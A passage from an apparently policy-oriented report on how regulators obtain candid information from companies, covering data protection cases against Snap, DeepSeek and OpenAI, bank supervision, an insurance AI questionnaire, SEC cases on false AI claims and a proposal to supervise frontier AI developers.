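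An AI developer is in the manufacturer's position most of the time. The company with the faulty address filter built it, advertises it and would have to pay to fix it. Disclosing the fault is especially risky shortly before a release, as it was for Boeing before certification, because an official who hears of it may ask for a delay. Once the filter has led to serious harm, the company's position is closer to Cruise's after the crash. NASA's scheme would offer no protection then, since it excludes accidents. A regulator would also have good reason to demand a full account under threat of prosecution.

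In some situations the pilot is the better comparison. Suppose an engineer sets up a safety test wrongly, notices a week later and corrects it before release. The company gained nothing from the mistake, it was easy to fix, and other developers may be making the same one. A regulator that punished the engineer or the company for reporting it would probably receive fewer such reports. The comparison does not hold if managers chose the weaker test to save time, because the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations.

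Deployers are often in the pilot's position too. A bank that finds its loan software giving erratic answers can report the supplier's fault much as a pilot reports a confusing approach to an airport. The bank may have found a danger in a model that a hundred other companies use, just as the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 found one in a procedure that other airlines also used.

A developer's employee has more difficulty staying anonymous. NASA accepts reports from anyone, so a Boeing engineer could in principle have written to it about MCAS. But only one aircraft had that software, and few people knew that its range had changed, so deleting the engineer's name would have done little to hide their identity from Boeing. Reports about an unreleased AI model would have the same problem. An existing agency or a proposed US AI Safety Board could receive the reports and withhold the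 details until tests found the same fault in several companies' models. That would better protect the employee who reported the fault, but users of the first model would wait longer for a warning.

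## Data protection authorities: consensual audits, fact-finding inspections and fines

Data protection law applied to AI companies early on because developers train models on personal data and chatbots collect more from users. Since 2023, regulators in Britain, South Korea, Hong Kong and Italy have used this law to examine AI companies. Their methods have ranged from a voluntary audit to an order blocking a company's service.

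### Audits of recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the British Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that make or supply AI tools for recruiters. These tools find candidates, screen applications and help choose between applicants. Every company agreed to its audit. The ICO's report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), covers how much data the companies collected, how they used personal information to train and test their tools, and how they dealt with accuracy and bias.

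The auditors found practices that job applicants had little chance of noticing. Some tools inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics, according to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). Other tools collected more personal information than they needed, or their makers had not tested them properly for accuracy. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, called the findings an "unprecedented insight" into information that companies usually guard closely.

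The audits led to 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. The ICO (2024) said that the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation. The audits may have changed less than this suggests, because a company can partially accept a recommendation while rejecting much of it, and a company that accepts one still has to change its software. The ICO also shared some of what it had learned with deployers by publishing questions for recruiters to ask before they buy such a tool.

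A company that knew its tool was unlawful would have had more reason to refuse an audit, so the companies that agreed may have been those that thought they had little to hide. The auditors still found plenty to correct at these companies, but some may not have realised that their practices were a problem and so saw no risk in agreeing. To measure this bias, one would need to know how many companies the ICO approached, how many declined and what an inspector would have found at those that declined. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits also left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, so they don't show how a chatbot developer would respond to the same invitation.

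### Snap's risk assessment

The ICO's dealings with Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, show how one company responded to a request it could refuse. Snap launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all British users on 19 April. It built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology, so it was a deployer of the underlying model. British law requires a company to assess the risks to people before using personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company has not reduced, the company must consult the Commissioner before going ahead.

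Snap asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place the day after the full British launch. The ICO then asked for the risk assessment, and *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) records what happened next.

| Date in 2023 | The ICO's request | Snap's response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Asks informally for the assessment | Declines, saying that the document is still changing, and offers to answer general questions instead |
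| 19 May | Issues an information notice for every version | Supplies only the latest version, dated 26 May, the day it replies |
| Late May | Asks again for the earlier versions | Supplies three, with parts blacked out |
| 2 June | Explains that the notice requires complete copies | Supplies all four in full on 5 June, after further emails |

The compulsory demand therefore took 17 days to produce the material that the informal request had not. Snap said it had blacked out confidential links to internal documents because a filing with another regulator had recently caused it a security problem. It also said the missing parts were not material. Both may have been true, but the ICO could not check the second claim without seeing the missing parts.

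Snap's reluctance is easy to understand, because an entry in the assessments helped prompt a formal investigation. All four versions rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as "accepted", yet Snap had not consulted the Commissioner. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to stop Snap using British users' data for My AI until the company had produced an adequate assessment. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) referred to a "worrying failure" to assess the risks to children.

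Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had judged the risk to be medium at meetings in February, but somebody had recorded it wrongly and nobody noticed the error in later versions. The Commissioner accepted this explanation, although he observed that Snap's account was inconsistent in places and that a process Snap called rigorous had repeated an important error four times. In May 2024 he decided that Snap had not broken the duty to consult him, and that a fifth assessment, which it had sent in November, met the legal requirements. He therefore had no grounds to issue the enforcement notice. The fifth assessment came almost nine months after the first launch, so a company can apparently avoid an order by waiting until it is threatened with one to complete the proper assessment it should have done at the start.

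The threat produced more information. The ICO had provisionally found that the first four versions of Snap's assessment did not properly explain how Snap used personal data for advertising. Snap later described how it detected that a user might want to buy something and sent the query, with the user's age group and other details, to Microsoft, which generated an advertisement. The ICO blacked out much of the technical detail when it published the decision, so it learned more than the public did. But Snap wrote the fifth assessment after it knew the accusations, so the assessment shows the company's best case.

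The ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the decision was not an "unequivocal 'all clear'" for My AI, because the ICO had not examined other questions, such as how long Snap kept users' data. The ICO could investigate a similar case more thoroughly today, because its new power to summon staff would let it question people who attended meetings like those in February instead of relying on one executive's statement.

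### South Korea's preliminary inspections

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) can inspect a company before anything has gone wrong. It conducts these preliminary inspections when the risk of a data breach is high and it sees a need to check for weaknesses, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. They normally result in recommendations.

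The PIPC's first dealings with OpenAI were less gentle. In July 2023 it fined the company 3.6 million won, about $3,000, for failing to give proper notice of a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* reports that the regulator also recommended that OpenAI cooperate with its future fact-gathering. In November it began a preliminary inspection of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn. The fine came before this inspection, but was so small that it is very unlikely to have discouraged OpenAI from sharing information.

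The inspection took about five months. In March 2024 the PIPC concluded that the companies generally met the basic requirements of data protection law but had some deficiencies, and it recommended improvements to all six, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*. That June it made recommendations to four companies that offer AI applications: SK Telecom, the photo app company Snow, the translation company DeepL and the medical AI company VUNO (Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators*).

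A company can reject a recommendation, but the procedure gives it good reason to accept. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that a company that accepts within ten days is treated as if it had received an official correction order, and must report back on what it has done. If it refuses, the PIPC may open a formal investigation or take other measures, according to Lee's *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (2025). This procedure resembles the lower steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The PIPC has also used the higher steps. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes a fine of 1.97 billion won for the shopping site AliExpress, and an order to delete an AI model after the payment company Kakao Pay had illegally sent data to China.

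The case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested the procedure in 2025. Its app was available in South Korea in January, and new downloads stopped in mid-February. The IAPP calls this a voluntary withdrawal, while The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the regulator halted downloads after DeepSeek admitted overlooking some local rules. DeepSeek could have considered the withdrawal voluntary and still expected an order if it refused.

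Investigators discovered the most damaging fact themselves, without relying on DeepSeek to disclose it. The app was silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The inspection found that DeepSeek had sent users' device and network information and the text of their prompts to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek then said that it had sent data to a ByteDance affiliate to improve the user experience, and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April. The company had also said that it did not collect data from children under 14, although it did not check users' ages at registration.

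DeepSeek corrected several faults during the inspection. It added age checks, and on 17 March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training, after the PIPC raised the issue (Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*). On 24 April the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, appoint a representative in South Korea and make other changes. Four days later DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy with a Korean version, and downloads resumed, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted the recommendations only in part. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

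Italy had much less success with the same company. Its regulator gave DeepSeek 20 days to answer questions about its data, then banned the service on 30 January 2025 after DeepSeek replied inadequately and argued that EU law did not apply to it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) contrasts the ban with South Korea's "sustained engagement", which brought the service back within ten weeks. This contrast doesn't show that a milder regulator gets better answers, because new users could not download the app in South Korea either, and DeepSeek had already accepted that Korean rules applied. Unlike Italy's regulator, the PIPC gave DeepSeek a clear way back into the market.

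The PIPC's recommendations did not fix every problem. In March 2026 it found that the privacy policies of generative AI services were still not clear enough, and that some apps made users log in or take several steps to read them. It discussed improvements with eleven companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*. These included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, all of which it had inspected two years before. The review covered more services than the first inspection, so it doesn't prove that those five ignored the earlier advice.

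### Hong Kong's compliance checks

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), has mostly examined organisations that deploy AI, such as banks, schools, hospitals and shops. It checked 28 organisations between August 2023 and February 2024, and 60 in 2025, according to *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (PCPD, 2025). In January 2026 it began checks on another 60, including six government departments.

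In the latest round of compliance checks, 57 of the 60 organisations used AI in their daily work, up from 48 the year before. In each round, 24 of the organisations using AI handled personal data with it. The regulator found no breach of the law in either round, according to Ng's *Half of Hong Kong organisations audited by watchdog collect personal data* for 2025 and PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) for this year.

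A clean record over 120 checks is surprising, given that even the Norwegian importers' self-audits found many violations. The laws and industries differ, and Hong Kong's organisations may have complied. But the published results suggest another explanation, because they mostly count whether organisations had the right documents and procedures. Of the 24 organisations that used personal data, 23 had tested their AI systems before using them, 19 had assessed the effects on privacy and 22 had a plan for data breaches. The results do not include what the tests found. The company with the faulty address filter would do well on such a list, because it tests its filter and employs a head of safety.

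The checks are more useful as a survey of practice. They showed, for example, that only seven of the 24 organisations mentioned AI when explaining to people how their data would be used, and that only five ran exercises in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Trends are harder to identify. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thought that several governance measures appeared to be weakening, while the PCPD described most results as the same as or similar to those of 2025. One organisation out of 24 changes a percentage by about four points, and the 2026 round added five sectors, so even the biggest change, a fall from about 79% to 29% in the share that kept personal data collected through AI, may partly reflect which organisations were sampled.

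### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected to the leak, the lack of age checks, the lack of proper information for the public and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data.

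On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had published an explanation of how it trained its models, created a form for objecting to the use of personal data and started asking users their age. Italians could use ChatGPT again (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). The block brought visible changes in about four weeks, and the loss of downloads in South Korea later had a similar effect on DeepSeek.

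Meanwhile the Garante used its compulsory powers to send OpenAI two sets of questions, and its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises the answers. OpenAI said that the leak might have affected 440 people in Italy. It said that more than 99% of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources, and that the rest was licensed or produced by the company. It also said that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because its models needed some to learn how language works and to answer questions. Some of this was already public, since OpenAI had published papers describing its use of public internet data for earlier models. The Garante learned more from OpenAI's internal risk assessment and its analysis of the legal basis for training.

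Those documents also helped the Garante build its case. The law required OpenAI to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training. The first draft of the risk assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and the legal analysis, which OpenAI produced only when asked, was undated. OpenAI said it had started to document the analysis on 11 January 2023. It also argued that European law had not applied to it until people in Europe adopted ChatGPT, which it had released as a research preview. The Garante treated OpenAI's belief that it could delay compliance until the product succeeded as proof of negligence.

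In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue for 2023, and announced the decision in December.

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training, poor information for the public and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to carry out the publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered | €5.68 million |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

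The smallest of these fines is the most relevant to candour, because OpenAI had reported the leak itself. It notified the Irish regulator within 72 hours and gave the number of people affected in each EU country. OpenAI said it had assumed that Ireland would pass the details on. The Garante replied that Ireland had no authority over OpenAI at the time, because the company had no office in the EU. It accepted that the report made the violation less serious, but still fined the company for telling the wrong regulator. A company in the same position now would be wise to notify every authority, which takes more work but gives each of them the facts.

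The second fine, which made up more than a third of the total, was over a publicity campaign. OpenAI had placed notices and an interview in Italian newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which considered the campaign inadequate. This fine had little to do with how OpenAI built ChatGPT or what it disclosed about it.

Silence would not have protected OpenAI on the main charge, even if a lawyer who read the decision might advise the next company to say less. OpenAI had to prove that it had complied, and it could not have done so without documents. The Garante also reduced the fine because of improvements OpenAI had made, including new privacy information and limits on personal data in training. Placing the burden of proof on a company gives it a reason to produce its records even when it expects punishment, but also a reason to write them with a regulator in mind.

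### The annulled fine

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a financial guarantee. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, after the Garante brought its charges but before it imposed the fine. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

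The Garante had tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the complaint about ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people, which it regarded as a continuing violation, and kept the violations it considered finished. The judge rejected this division because it would make a regulator's authority depend on the disputed question of whether each violation was continuing. This reasoning makes it clearer which regulator is in charge, but it may leave some conduct without one. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If it cannot, a developer could launch in Europe without an office, open one while regulators are investigating and escape any fine they have not yet imposed. DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities have been investigating separately, could try this.

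According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision was the only final enforcement action of its kind against generative AI in Europe. Its annulment weakens the threat behind later requests for information, since a developer may reasonably expect a long dispute over which regulator is in charge before it pays anything. But under the judgment, national regulators can still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. A regulator outside Ireland can therefore still threaten to interrupt a service, and an interruption in Italy led OpenAI to change ChatGPT there long before any fine.

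## Financial regulators: examinations, thematic reviews and supervision

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For the larger banks, they have dedicated teams that each monitor one bank continuously, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* by Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor. The agencies therefore seldom have to question a large bank from a distance, the way the Garante questioned OpenAI.

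### Why banks talk to examiners

An examination of one part of a bank's business, such as its lending to property developers, usually has four steps:

1. Examiners request documents, including loan files, board minutes and the bank's own audit reports. The bank has to supply them.
2. They interview staff and discuss what they have found with managers.
3. They send the bank a confidential letter listing the problems it should fix. The findings also affect the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5.
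4. They check whether the bank has fixed the problems. If it has not, the agency can issue a formal order.

Tarullo writes that most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, but it usually changes what the bank does. Much of it concerns practices that no statute or regulation mentions. A bank examiner who found something like the faulty address filter could therefore ask the bank to fix it before anyone had written a rule about filters.

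Secrecy makes it safer for a bank to be frank with examiners. The examination report and the rating belong to the agency, and a bank that publishes them without permission may be committing a crime. Secrecy matters more to a bank than to most companies because depositors who hear of a problem may withdraw their money and make the problem much worse. The protection covers what supervisors write and conclude, but a court can still order the bank to produce its own business records, and a bank with shareholders must still tell them about serious losses.

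A company that shows a lawyer's confidential advice to an outsider normally risks losing legal privilege over it against everyone, including people who are suing the company. Under a law passed in 2006, a bank that gives such a document to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. The law does not preserve the privilege against the supervisor, so the bank is not guaranteed leniency. Banks and agencies also disagree about whether examiners can demand privileged documents or only accept them when banks offer them. Still, under a similar law for AI, the chatbot company could show a supervisor an awkward test it had run through its lawyers and keep the privilege against the users whose addresses the filter had revealed.

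The supervisors also have sanctions in reserve, which took a century to develop. The OCC began supervising national banks after Congress passed the National Banking Act in 1863. Its main remedy when a bank broke the law was to close it, which was often far too severe. It could demand that an imprudent bank change its practices, but could do little if the bank refused and had broken no rule. Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices and the power to remove bank officials in 1966, and civil fines in 1978. These sanctions are the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Banks also need the agencies' approval for mergers and new branches, so misleading an examiner may count against a bank years later in an unrelated decision.

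The confidentiality of bank examinations makes it difficult to measure its effect on banks' candor. Banks reported worse assets under stricter supervisors, which suggests that confidentiality alone does not explain their answers. Regulators who copied the confidentiality without the sanctions might get less candor than they expected.

### What examiners ask banks about AI

In 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve began using routine examinations to learn how banks use AI. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports the examiners' questions, citing three people familiar with the matter. Examiners ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also ask whether a tool can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, who has the authority to shut it down, and how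 the bank would manage if a supplier's system suffered a safety breach.

The supervisors were not yet telling banks what to do. The three sources said AI was moving much faster than regulators usually learn and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. In April the OCC said the three agencies also planned a formal request for information, to gather comments before deciding whether to act. An examination should get more unflattering answers than a public request, because the bank's reply stays confidential and the examiner can ask to see the system.

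Banks are deployers, however, and often depend on a developer for information about a model. Roland (2026) reported in *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says* that regulators were considering supervisory approaches to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. An examiner can ask a bank how it has prepared for attacks that use such a model, but would have to ask Anthropic for the results of its own tests. The Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine some suppliers directly, but only on the services they perform for banks, which would be a small part of a developer's work.

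### Reviews in Australia and Britain

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) published a thematic review of AI, *Beware the gap*, in October 2024. It covered 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, which described 624 uses of AI. Just over half of the firms had a policy that considered fairness or bias towards customers, and fewer had a policy on telling customers about AI. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website on AI governance, ASIC relied on its existing powers over market conduct. Singapore's central bank published a review of banks' AI in the same year.

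ASIC reported its findings without naming firms, but warned that existing law already applied to AI and that it could still take enforcement action. Since then, the firms have faced few new burdens that they could attribute to their answers. In December 2025 the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws. A duty to tell people about some automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026, but it comes from a separate reform of privacy law. The next review should therefore be easier, because firms that described their gaps in 2023 and 2024 have little evidence of a ratchet effect, in which disclosure leads to stricter requirements, though a new government could still introduce them.

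Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tries to learn about AI while firms are testing it. Its AI Live Testing scheme is a kind of regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product with guidance and some relief from penalties. Firms that apply and are accepted try out AI in real markets. The relief is modest, and the firms remain responsible for complying with the FCA's rules. The FCA named NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first participants in December 2025. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has said that the FCA will not pursue firms every time something goes wrong with AI and will concentrate on egregious failures that firms do not deal with.

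A firm could not enforce that reassurance, and "egregious" is open to interpretation. The FCA's older sandbox offers firmer protection. In some cases the FCA will tell a firm in writing that it does not expect to take disciplinary action over unexpected problems, provided that the firm is open with the regulator, keeps to the agreed test and treats customers fairly. A firm that hides a fault therefore loses the protection. The protection lasts only as long as the test and does not stop customers from suing.

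### An AI questionnaire for American insurers

State governments regulate insurance in the United States and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026 a group of states began piloting a questionnaire about insurers' use of AI, and twelve eventually took part. The pilot had the aims of an exploratory inspection. According to NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the regulators wanted to find out whether the questionnaire helped insurers explain how they govern AI and helped regulators understand it. They also wanted to know what training they needed themselves.

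The questionnaire has four parts, which regulators can shorten or change. The table describes the fifth draft, which the NAIC (2026) discussed in late August.

| Part | What the regulator asks for |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area of the business, how many are new, which types affect customers or finances, and a list of models with the company's own risk ratings |
| B | The company's AI programme, the board's role, how it tests its own and suppliers' systems, and whether AI led to staff cuts |
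| C | For each high-risk model: its version, limitations, risks and last test date, and any official action over its use |
| D | Which of 24 listed types of data the models use, from weather to race and voice analysis, and who supplies them |

A regulator can start with Part A and stop there if the company makes little use of AI. If it continues, much depends on which models count as high-risk, which the company decides by its own criteria. The commissioners have partly addressed this by explicitly requesting the list of models and asking that each rating reflect the risk before any safeguards, so a company should not rate a dangerous model as safe because it trusts its controls. The company still assigns the ratings, however, and Snap's dispute with the ICO over whether its staff had meant "high" or "medium" shows how much can depend on a single rating.

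Most of the questions are also about procedures, as in Hong Kong's compliance checks. A company has to explain how it finds and resolves errors and how it tests a model's accuracy, but the draft has no line for the faults the tests found. One broad question about known failures, like the direct question in Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment, would help close that gap.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, advised the commissioners on this in August. Insurers' most consistent claim to AM Best was that a human was involved in decisions, but they usually made it in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation. Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. In Imsirovic's view, a monitoring screen that never leads to any change is weak evidence, and two companies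 with the same policy can govern AI very differently in practice. A history of overruled decisions would also be harder to produce just before an examination than a written policy.

### Whether the answers can count against an insurer

The fifth draft does not rule out using an insurer's answers to punish it. It says that regulators will consider the answers when they identify the insurer's risks, and that the answers should affect the planned examination and any further procedures. The project summary adds that the pilot does not prevent a state from taking other regulatory action over AI. Some states used the questionnaire within market conduct examinations, which check how insurers treat customers and can lead to penalties. The main reassurance is only that regulators do not intend the governance questions to create new requirements.

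In December 2025, trade groups for every main branch of the insurance industry complained in a joint letter that the programme was "voluntary for regulators while compulsory for companies", Shadow AI Watch reports. Karin Gyger of the American Council of Life Insurers questioned whether findings could lead to penalties. In the letter, the groups also objected to the "lack of detail and guidance" about the pilot, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner later advised insurers to treat a request as an early examination, and the firm's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned that participation could be mandatory for companies.

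The complaint is accurate, since the draft describes its exhibits as optional for regulators and an insurer under examination cannot refuse to answer. But the same is true of most inspections, because the regulator decides whom to inspect. The insurers' objection about uncertainty was stronger. Each state could change the questions, choose its own legal basis and decide later how to use the answers, so an insurer could not know in advance what a frank answer might lead to.

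The insurance industry asked for the questionnaire to stay within formal examinations. At a meeting in December 2025, David Snyder, who represented property and casualty insurers, called confidentiality one of his members' most important concerns (NAIC, 2026). He explained that examination law generally provides confidentiality, but many states offer little of it when an insurer files its rates for approval. The regulators agreed to remove references to rate filings. The insurers therefore preferred a compulsory but confidential inspection to a looser inquiry without confidentiality, which supports the idea that publicity can worry a firm more than compulsion does.

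They did not get quite what they wanted, as the NAIC (2026) minutes for June show that some states were by then using separate surveys or data requests instead of examinations, or a mixture of both. Under the fifth draft, states will keep answers confidential in line with their own authority, so the protection depends on the state and on the law it cites. The regulators had declined to cite a single model law on confidentiality because not every state had adopted it.

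The regulators refused to exclude systems that only influence a human decision, or to leave out financial risk. The life insurers wanted regulators to accept any answer given to another state in the past twelve months, but the regulators added only a sentence saying that they "may" accept one that is still current. They also removed some questions about indirect effects, which insurers had found too vague.

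By August the most visible result of the pilot was a better questionnaire. The states had learned that companies confused "models" with "systems" and did not know how large an effect had to be before they should report it. The states also added a separate count for generalised linear models, a long-established statistical method that insurers use to set prices. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, said companies' engagement had been very positive. The states were also surveying the companies, but companies have good reason to soften their criticism in a survey from their own regulator.

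The commissioners planned to consider a final version in November 2026. Two of the pilot states have meanwhile gone further. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that California had begun asking insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI. Connecticut may have planned this independently of the pilot. But an insurer that had just told the state how seldom it tested its models could easily conclude that its disclosure had led to stricter requirements, as the ratchet effect predicts.

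### Penalties for false claims about AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used enforcement against firms that exaggerate their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled its first such cases for $400,000 in total. Delphia had falsely said that it used its clients' data, including their social media and spending records, to make its investment predictions.

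Delphia's case began with an examination. According to the SEC's order, Delphia told examiners in 2021 that it had never used client data in this way. It corrected some of its documents but kept making similar claims until 2023. The admission alone did not lead to the penalty, since Delphia had two years to stop making the claims. But the case shows that what a firm tells an SEC examiner can later appear in a public enforcement order. A bank's admission to its supervisor usually stays private, at least while the bank is fixing the problem.

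In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice system for drive-through restaurants, which needed human help with most orders. It imposed no fine, partly because the company had cooperated and taken corrective steps. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app that supposedly bought goods automatically. Contract workers had been completing the purchases by hand.

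These cases punish false statements but don't require a firm to reveal a fault it has never mentioned. They do affect a firm that has already made claims about its product, such as the chatbot company whose website calls its filter reliable. Once the engineer has written the memo, the company knows that the claim is doubtful, and leaving it on the website becomes riskier if investors rely on it. The easiest response is to delete the word "reliable", which makes the website more truthful but leaves the regulator and the users no better informed about long conversations.

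### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills wants governments to oversee the developers of the most capable models much as they oversee banks. A law would prohibit developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information, read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees at every level. They would also see unreleased models and learn how the developer used AI in its own work.

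At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills expects this range of responses to encourage candour, because a company that is forthcoming can hope for lighter oversight. That range would also let a government learn about risks that are still speculative without writing rigid rules for them.

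The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says supervision should be used only when no other kind of regulation could achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these three conditions, despite four risks.

The first danger is capture, since supervisors may become too deferential to companies that know more and pay far better. Wills proposes recruiting people who want to serve the public and giving them real decisions to make. That may attract good staff, but it doesn't keep them independent after three years of meetings with the same company. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on Wills's argument, also treats capture as a particular danger of this model.

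The scope of supervision may also grow until it burdens companies and distracts officials from the worst dangers. Wills would limit it to the most capable systems and the most serious risks, and leave the rest to other regulators. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Changing the threshold would require the kind of discretion it was meant to limit.

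Supervisors who hold developers' secrets would attract spies and hackers. Wills calls for strong protection against leaks and attacks. Weak protection can also make firms less candid with their supervisor, as banking shows. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading about 100 officials' emails for more than a year, including messages about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back what they sent the agency electronically. A developer would have at least as much reason to hold back information if a breach could expose a model's design or a way around its safeguards.

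Wills's least developed reply is to the objection that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily. They might favour one company, punish another or block a useful product, and Wills relies on careful design and on hiring the right people to prevent this. Official attitudes can also change quickly. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force warned developers that they had to report security incidents or face unspecified consequences. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that on 12 November task force officials advised agencies to limit liability for the next twelve months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more. A developer that found a fault late in that period could not be sure how officials would treat its report, because their attitude might change before they read it.

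### How bank supervision has failed

Tarullo's article bears mainly on Wills's third condition, that supervision could achieve its objective. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the spring of 2023, and politicians, bankers and the supervisory agencies themselves largely agreed that poor supervision was partly to blame. The weaknesses in supervision had lasted several years, under agency leaders appointed by both parties.

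Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of the facts but did not make the bank act on them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, reported 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at its peers. The bank's published accounts showed large losses on its bonds. Supervisors had been planning to downgrade its rating for the risk from rising interest rates, but the bank failed before they did so.

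Tarullo argues that such failures are likely to recur, even under leaders who believe in strong supervision. Senior officials cannot easily see what their examiners are doing, and Congress and the public can see even less. To keep control, agencies give examiners standard procedures, but these discourage the independent judgement that is the reason for having supervisors. This can leave risks poorly controlled while banks face pointless demands. The secrecy that helps banks speak freely presumably contributes to the problem, because it also hides examiners' inaction.

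Congress has also never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Tarullo suggests that supervisors should now protect the balance between lending and risk set by the capital and liquidity rules, and look for activities that get around those rules. An AI supervisor would have few such rules, so it would decide for itself how much risk was acceptable, much like the early OCC. Wills regards that freedom as an advantage while knowledge is poor, and it does let supervisors act on faults that no rule covers. But almost any accident could then count as a supervisory failure, and a supervisor who expects blame may block too much or avoid recording what a company has admitted.

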